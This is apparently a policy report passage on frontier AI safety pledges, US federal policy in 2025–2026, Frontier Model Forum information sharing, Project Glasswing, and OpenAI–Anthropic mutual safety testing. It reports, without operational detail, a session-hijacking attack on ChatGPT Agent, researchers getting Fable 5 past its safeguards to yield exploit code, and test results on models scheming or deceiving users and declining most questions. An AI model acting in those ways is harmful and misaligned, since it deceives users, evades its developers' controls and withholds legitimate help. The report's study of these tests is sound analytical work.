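The argument about a lone pause leaves out the influence a public pledge can have on other companies. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If that is right, weakening the policy could encourage others to weaken theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. One reviewer for the Institute blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining "safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Meta and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks about six to eight weeks after Anthropic did, but OpenAI had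 added its exception ten months before Anthropic's change.

The pause pledge has lapsed at these four companies, though none of them is known to have faced the situation it was written for. The pledge may still have changed what Anthropic did while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and the ASL-3 safeguards it put into use in May 2025 match what the policy required. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps those safeguards and adds regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. A later revision gave the power to approve the reviewers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

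Anthropic has also held back a model without an unconditional pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, before releasing a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right. This doesn't commit it to pausing, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on Anthropic to do the same.

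Of the signatories that had conditions for halting both development and deployment, the Institute criticised all except Microsoft and G42, which it did not assess. The leading developers now mostly talk about slowing down together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. A promise that depends on rivals' behaviour has force only if each company can reliably find out what the others are doing, and the Seoul commitments did not provide a way to do that.

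## 2025 to 2026: the change in US federal policy and its effect on coordination

A government can learn things about competing AI developers that they can't learn about each other. The Biden administration had started to collect such information through an executive order in October 2023, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. For the next year, his administration mostly treated AI safety rules as obstacles to growth. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, and later ordered restrictions that took the company's two newest models offline.

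### From safety to competition

The change of tone was clearest at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

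In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which had more than 90 proposals, many of them about building data centres faster, exporting American technology and removing regulations. But the plan also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration had dropped the language of safety and ended the duty to report, but it kept the government's testers.

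The Trump administration also tried to stop the states from writing their own rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June. Colorado's law has little to do with severe risks from frontier models, but by joining the suit the federal government showed other states that it was willing to challenge their laws in court.

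### What became of the testing agreements

The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place through the change in federal policy. In August 2024 each company had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, and would do joint research with each company on measuring and reducing risks. The announcement mentioned no power for officials to delay a release, and the full terms were not public.

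In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the model could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to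 match the new administration's priorities.

The companies seem to have kept this promise, and more of them now make it. A common tester could also help with the problem that undermined the pause pledges, since CAISI can compare rivals' models without any of them revealing secrets to the others. But companies can adjust their plans to the results only if they see them. Days after Trump signed an order on frontier models in June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

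### Did the companies need a convenor?

The White House had brought companies together to make the 2023 pledges and the narrower 2024 pledges on sexual images. After the repeal, it collected industry promises on other subjects, such as AI education, but it doesn't seem to have obtained another joint pledge on the safety of frontier models until September 2026. This supports the view that the White House had stopped bringing developers together to coordinate on safety.

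However, the White House had done little beyond bringing the companies together. It created no system for monitoring the 2023 pledges, so Trump had no federal monitoring to abolish. The members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed their agreement to share threat information in March 2025, two months after the repeal. They may have been planning it for longer, but they evidently didn't need a sympathetic White House to finish it. Officials probably helped more in getting competitors to make public promises than in getting them to share information privately.

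### Did breaking a promise become cheaper?

Several companies retreated from promises soon after the repeal. Google deleted its ban on AI for weapons two weeks later. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although it had promised in 2023 to report on significant new models. The card followed about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that allows it to loosen its safeguards if rivals are less careful.

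The companies' websites are weaker evidence. In early March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from the part of its site that tracked them. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. OpenAI left its 2023 announcement of the commitments online. Neither fact reveals much about conduct, because a company can keep testing after it deletes a page or stop testing while the page stays up. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep, so a missing page may not mean a change of policy.

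The timing also fits other explanations. In February 2025, weeks after the repeal, Meta and Amazon published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, even though the repeal had supposedly left them freer to ignore such promises. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use a year earlier, under Biden. The 2023 pledges carried no penalties under either president. A hostile White House may have made breaking a promise less embarrassing, but competition and military demand explain most of these cases at least as well.

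Federal policy had a clearer effect on developers' promises, which became riskier to keep. In 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on the use of its models.

### Did the work move elsewhere?

Much of the activity after January 2025 took place outside the federal government. The Forum's members exchanged information, the European Union finished a code of practice for developers, and California passed a law on frontier AI. New York followed with a similar law in December 2025. By June 2026, companies faced duties from federal, state and international bodies, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) described.

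The repeal of Biden's order didn't cause most of these developments in Europe and California. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024, and experts began drafting the code that autumn. California's law was a milder successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. Both would probably have existed even if Biden's order had remained in force. The repeal mattered because it left them as the main binding rules for American developers.

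Some companies also tried to limit their obligations under state law. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Anthropic endorsed California's bill the next month. A law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks adds little burden for a company that already publishes one, and it holds competitors to the same requirement.

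### The European code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU. Following the code is one accepted way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it another way.

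Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

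xAI had stayed out of most earlier pledges, but it had signed in Seoul, and the safety chapter overlaps heavily with what it promised there. Meta's refusal didn't release it from the Act, though it could expect more questions from regulators about how it was complying.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using a very large amount of computing power. The law, which METR compared with the companies' own policies, requires each of these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

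California now requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked bad publicity.

Several older promises have become duties under one or both sets of rules:

| Earlier promise | European code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds and publish a framework (Seoul) | Write a framework with measurable tiers of risk and give it to the EU's AI Office. Publish a summary only where this helps to reduce risk | Publish the framework and follow it |
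| Report on significant new models (White House) | Send the AI Office a safety report before release | Publish a report by the time of release |
| Use outside testers (White House) | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Meet a stated security goal | Describe the protections in the framework, then follow it |
| Tell governments about dangers (White House) | Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
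| Halt if the risk is intolerable (Seoul) | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria | Required only if the company's framework says so |

The European code requires a company's framework to include at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, but the company doesn't have to publish the full framework. Mistral, for example, could meet its European duties without publishing anything on its website that would satisfy the Seoul commitment.

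The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 Anthropic was reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. On that figure, its maximum EU fine would be $540 million.

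### How much the laws preserve

AI developers had promised to publish a framework, report on new models and tell governments about serious incidents, and the law now requires all three. The pause pledge has survived only in a weak form. In Europe, a signatory of the code still can't go ahead with a model if it considers the risks unacceptable, but it chooses the criteria for deciding that. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Anthropic could rewrite its pause pledge in February 2026 without violating the law.

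Making frameworks binding gives companies more reason to keep their promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to promise less or use vaguer language. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. A company that expects such disputes might respond by writing either tighter or looser rules. Nobody has shown that SB 53 caused any company to weaken its framework.

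### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts let the military use Claude widely, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on the second day.

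A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Claude was then the only model on the classified systems, so Anthropic had some bargaining power as long as nobody offered a replacement.

At first, Anthropic's rivals seemed to support it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's "red lines" (OPB, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

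Within hours of the government's announcement that it was blacklisting Anthropic, OpenAI had a deal to put its models on classified systems. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits that Anthropic had wanted. It also let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found it unclear how both could be true. He raised the possibility that the contract merely pointed to existing law and military policy. OpenAI said it also had a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, kept control of its technical safeguards, and would have its own cleared staff involved.

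Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. This was a clever way to seek a common standard, because it didn't require competing companies to agree on anything among themselves. By May, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear from that phrase whether the others got the same limits as OpenAI.

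Rivals and their staff helped Anthropic in court. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Microsoft also filed a brief, in which it pointed out that the government had publicly used one of the legal powers involved only once before, against a foreign company, as The Decoder reported. Although Microsoft had supported Anthropic's right to refuse, it was among the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon less than two months later.

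The courts have split, partly because the government acted under two different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on one designation, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

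Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract. Hegseth's claim that no military contractor could do any business with the company was a larger threat, though several legal experts thought he had no power to enforce it. Even so, other developers have now seen the government treat a published limit on use as a security risk, which gives them a reason to avoid such limits or to write ones that only restate the law.

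### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners received them. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of the models' hacking abilities, and agencies were to work out the details by 1 August. Trump had been due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR called the signed order scaled back, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) called the two versions nearly identical. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

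A week later Anthropic released two versions of one powerful model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, to help them defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Frontier Model Forum member, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

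The Commerce Department learned of the report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce had a weak public case. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tests are specific enough for a competitor to repeat. The legal basis was also doubtful. The department treated access to a model over the internet as an export under export-control law, although its published opinions had long held that remote access to software generally was not one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends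 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

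The episode changed how more than one company acted. On the same day as the partial release, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was launching its new models first to a small group of partners. The suspension also prompted Anthropic to work on a common jailbreak score, which would give officials a better basis for deciding when to intervene. No voluntary pledge since 2023 had produced results so quickly, but the companies were acting under the threat that the government might suspend their best products.

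A company may also become less open with its rivals if a flaw they find in its model can lead to a government ban. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Has federal policy turned again?

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on AI exports because it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later the same department imposed a far broader restriction on two models than any Biden had imposed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this a remarkable contrast and noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The later request to another developer suggests that the concern about hacking extended beyond Anthropic, though it doesn't rule out retaliation.

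The administration has given up its hands-off approach to the most capable models, but it hasn't returned to Biden's. It relies on private letters and requests, and on tests whose results it mostly doesn't publish. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington was now willing to stop a model from spreading but hadn't settled who should decide or what evidence should be enough. Developers can't plan releases around unwritten rules, and the public can't judge whether officials acted on good grounds.

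In September the White House again collected promises from AI developers, with six companies committing to audits and internal controls. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Critics including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate in a letter to make audits mandatory and to let the government, rather than the companies, set the standards.

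Congress was slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By early December, members had proposed three stronger bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

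- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. The government could also require limits on how fast models become more capable.

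None of the three proposed federal rules would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force alongside any of them. As recently as June, a bipartisan draft had proposed temporarily suspending some of those state laws, and the administration had spent much of 2025 trying to get rid of them.

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Under a written licensing system, every developer would at least know what it had to show, which Anthropic did not know when it released Fable 5. But none of the proposals has passed, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take effect only 18 months after it became law, so they could not apply before the middle of 2028.

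## 2025 to 2026: rivals share threats, flaws and test results

While federal policy changed, the leading developers began sharing information they had previously kept private. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and flaws. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave several rivals an unreleased model that finds flaws in software. Each step required a company to give a competitor something useful, which most of the earlier pledges did not. Much of this cooperation happened out of public view.

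### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

All six members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum and the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the companies could share and how to protect them legally, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They settled on three categories:

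| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Signs that a hacking group is trying to steal model weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A test result suggesting that a model could help make a biological weapon |

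The agreement focuses on weapons, advanced cyberattacks and similar dangers to the public, so a company that finds its chatbot giving biased advice about loans would have to raise the problem elsewhere. None of the agreement's categories covers prices, customers or launch dates, and companies outside the Forum do not take part.

The Forum has described the rules in more detail than the route a report takes, but its accounts give the main steps:

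1. A company finds something, such as a jailbreak, and decides whether to share it. The agreement is voluntary, so the company may keep the discovery to itself.
2. If it does share, the information must fit one of the three categories. It goes through the Forum's confidential channel to the teams at other companies that work on the same problem.
3. The recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety or security. They may, for instance, improve a filter, write a new test or prepare for a similar attack.

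The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine purposes. The hardest to police is using shared material to create training data that fixes a known safety gap, because training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful to customers. The Forum's published accounts don't explain who would notice if a company went beyond that purpose, or what would happen to the company.

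Antitrust law probably explains much of this design. If a court examined the exchange, the companies could point to a safety purpose for each message and a rule against using it for anything else. The limits also protect trade secrets, since an engineer who explains how a jailbreak works may reveal something about how the model works.

The Forum began with low-risk material. Before the companies signed, it arranged briefings on Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models, which the two companies were publishing anyway. The briefings put researchers in touch with their counterparts at other companies. OpenAI had lacked such contacts in 2019, when it often didn't know whom to call about a copy of GPT-2.

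### What the members have shared

Eleven months after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds they had agreed on. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as a question about a virus that might come from a student or a terrorist, and to assemble data for testing how models respond to them.

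In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum went further and wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example. Outsiders can't tell how many reports the members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly anyone fixed a flaw, or whether any company withheld its most embarrassing discoveries.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publicly describing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish summary figures without that risk, such as how many jailbreaks members exchanged in a year, the fewest that any member sent, and the share of relevant flaws that recipients fixed within ten days. An outside auditor could check the figures under a confidentiality agreement.

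The agreement probably changed what the companies do. They promised at the White House in July 2023 to share such information, but took 20 months to set up a regular way of doing it. Without the Forum, each pair of companies would have needed its own legal arrangements. On the available evidence, though, the promise counts as partly kept, because the only accounts of the sharing come from the Forum and its members.

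The Forum has also built less than its founding mandate called for, which included channels between companies, governments and others with a stake in safety. In February 2026 it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. A jailbreak that works on several members' models may well work on xAI's Grok or Mistral's models too, and those companies would have to discover it themselves.

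### The legal protection the Forum wants

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, and may concern a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum recommends keeping the two separate, because companies will share less if every warning to another company might oblige them to notify a regulator. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have its own rules for reporting incidents.

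The concern about near misses is reasonable. An engineer who notices odd behaviour in a test should be able to ask other companies if they have seen the same thing, even if nobody has yet decided whether it was an incident. But six companies could then all know about a serious problem while officials did not. California and the European Union already require developers to report certain incidents. Telling a rival first shouldn't release a company from that duty, and the Forum does not propose that it should.

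In June, Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust and export rules, and for clearer rules on when information that a company volunteers to a government agency could become public. Otherwise, a company might warn an agency in confidence about a weakness and later see the warning published.

Export control is a concern even though the companies are all American. American rules can treat giving technical information to a foreign national as an export, including inside the United States, and the companies employ many foreign researchers. The concern would become more pressing if the Forum admitted a foreign developer such as Cohere or Mistral.

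### Older exchanges in cybersecurity

Other industries have shared information about threats for much longer. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, and financial companies opened one the following year. When one bank sees a new kind of attack, it can warn the others through the centre, sometimes without revealing that it was the victim. Meserole described the Forum's channel as a complement to the ISACs.

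The ISACs have had two advantages, the first of which is legal. The cybersecurity law of 2015 protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits over sharing threat information, exempted the information they gave the government from public-records requests, and limited how regulators could use it. The Forum's members would like similar protections for sharing information about flaws in AI models.

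The second advantage is that banks mostly share news of attackers, who threaten all of them, and seldom compete over whose software has fewer security flaws. A jailbreak is a defect in an AI developer's own product. If OpenAI learns that a certain phrasing gets Claude to help with a dangerous task, its sales staff could use that to win customers from Anthropic. This is one reason the Forum's limits on the use of shared information are so detailed, and perhaps why it has kept its exchange to six members, while the largest ISACs have thousands.

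Experience in cybersecurity is also a reason for caution about claims of success. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of threat indicators passing through one government exchange had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, although companies could still join it. The public knows this because an independent official had access to the numbers, and the Forum has no one in that role.

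### Working together against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were training models on the three companies' outputs in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration rare.

All three companies had warned of model copying in February. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*. OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, and Google warned of a growing number of attempts to copy Gemini. These claims come from the companies themselves, which have an obvious interest in making them.

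Anthropic's figures work out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might have, so a single account may look innocent. Pooling information could help because, if Google blocks a group of accounts and shares what they had in common, Anthropic may recognise the same customer among its own accounts.

Distillation fits the Forum's agreement only loosely. Its category of threats includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and someone who opens a false account to copy one is arguably doing that. But the members wrote the agreement to deal with weapons and large cyberattacks, not copying. The Forum seems unsure how far the companies can go, since Meserole said in his testimony that guidance on distillation specifically would be "especially valuable".

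The public could benefit from this work, because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish their models' weights, so anyone could misuse such a copy. MiniMax has also never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

The companies have at least as much to gain. The AI Report puts a distilled model's performance at up to 80 or 90 per cent of the original's, with much less computing power. Such a model can sell for far less. If a Chinese developer copied Claude, kept every safeguard and never released the weights, the danger to the public would be much smaller, but Anthropic would still lose customers. The companies would presumably want to stop that developer too. Cheaper models benefit most of their users, so stopping distillation could make the public safer from some kinds of misuse but also raise prices.

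Commercial interest therefore explains the cooperation better than safety does, although both motives are real. Commercial interest also creates the bigger antitrust problem. When two companies tell each other about suspicious accounts and each decides independently what to do, they are like two shops warning each other about a thief. If they agreed never to serve a particular rival, a court might consider that a boycott.

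There is no public evidence that the exchange has reduced copying. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that American companies were still warning the authorities about sophisticated distillation in September, and that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese developers. Martindale thought direct attempts might be simple enough to stop. But a developer can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, and the model's maker may never find out.

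### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first major one of its kind between two developers.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the Claude models also do this in some settings. Each company switched off some of the external filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. The testers wanted to know what kinds of bad behaviour a model might attempt under difficult conditions, and did not try to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

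OpenAI reported these results for the Claude models:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a secret that the developer has told the model not to reveal | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on the easier of two tests |
| Obeying the developer when a user pushes for something else | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors in the automatic grading |
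| Making false statements | Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, and was often wrong when it did answer. o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more false statements |
| Scheming, such as deceiving the user to reach a goal | Sonnet 4 and o3 did it least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than without |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either company. In the second test, for example, OpenAI reused conversations that its human testers had devised to find weaknesses in its own models. Claude had different weaknesses, which those conversations were less likely to expose, so its lead may mean little. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping conclusions.

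In its report, Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of such tests is "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

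One company announced that its competitor's model was better aligned than its own, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted good publicity. Both companies also published their methods and examples of failures, which the Forum's exchange does not give the public. But the exercise couldn't have stopped a dangerous release, because every model tested was already on the market.

The effects of the tests are harder to show. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, including less flattery of users and better resistance to misuse. But it had launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and it wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI valued the exercise for confirming those problems and for covering some unusual scenarios that its own staff had not tried, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing.

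OpenAI also wrote about making "future iterations" easier with shared testing software. No second round seems to have followed, perhaps partly because of commercial rivalry. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

A formal repeat may also have become less necessary. Anthropic later announced Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to put other models through such scenarios, on its *Alignment Science Blog*. With tools like this, a developer or a university can test any model on the market without the maker's help. They still need the maker's cooperation to test a model before release or without its filters, and a rival's help would be most useful in those tests.

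### Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar.

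Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners at the launch on 7 April. They were Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models that compete with Claude, but Anthropic needed them because they also make software that billions of people use. OpenAI and Meta were not among the named partners.

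Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. At those prices, a scan that read a billion tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $37,500. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to use the model for defence and to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

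Anthropic kept that promise in half the time, reporting on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which helps run a large share of the world's websites, had found 400 of these. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

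Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show how much slower it is to repair a flaw than to find one:

| Stage, for flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
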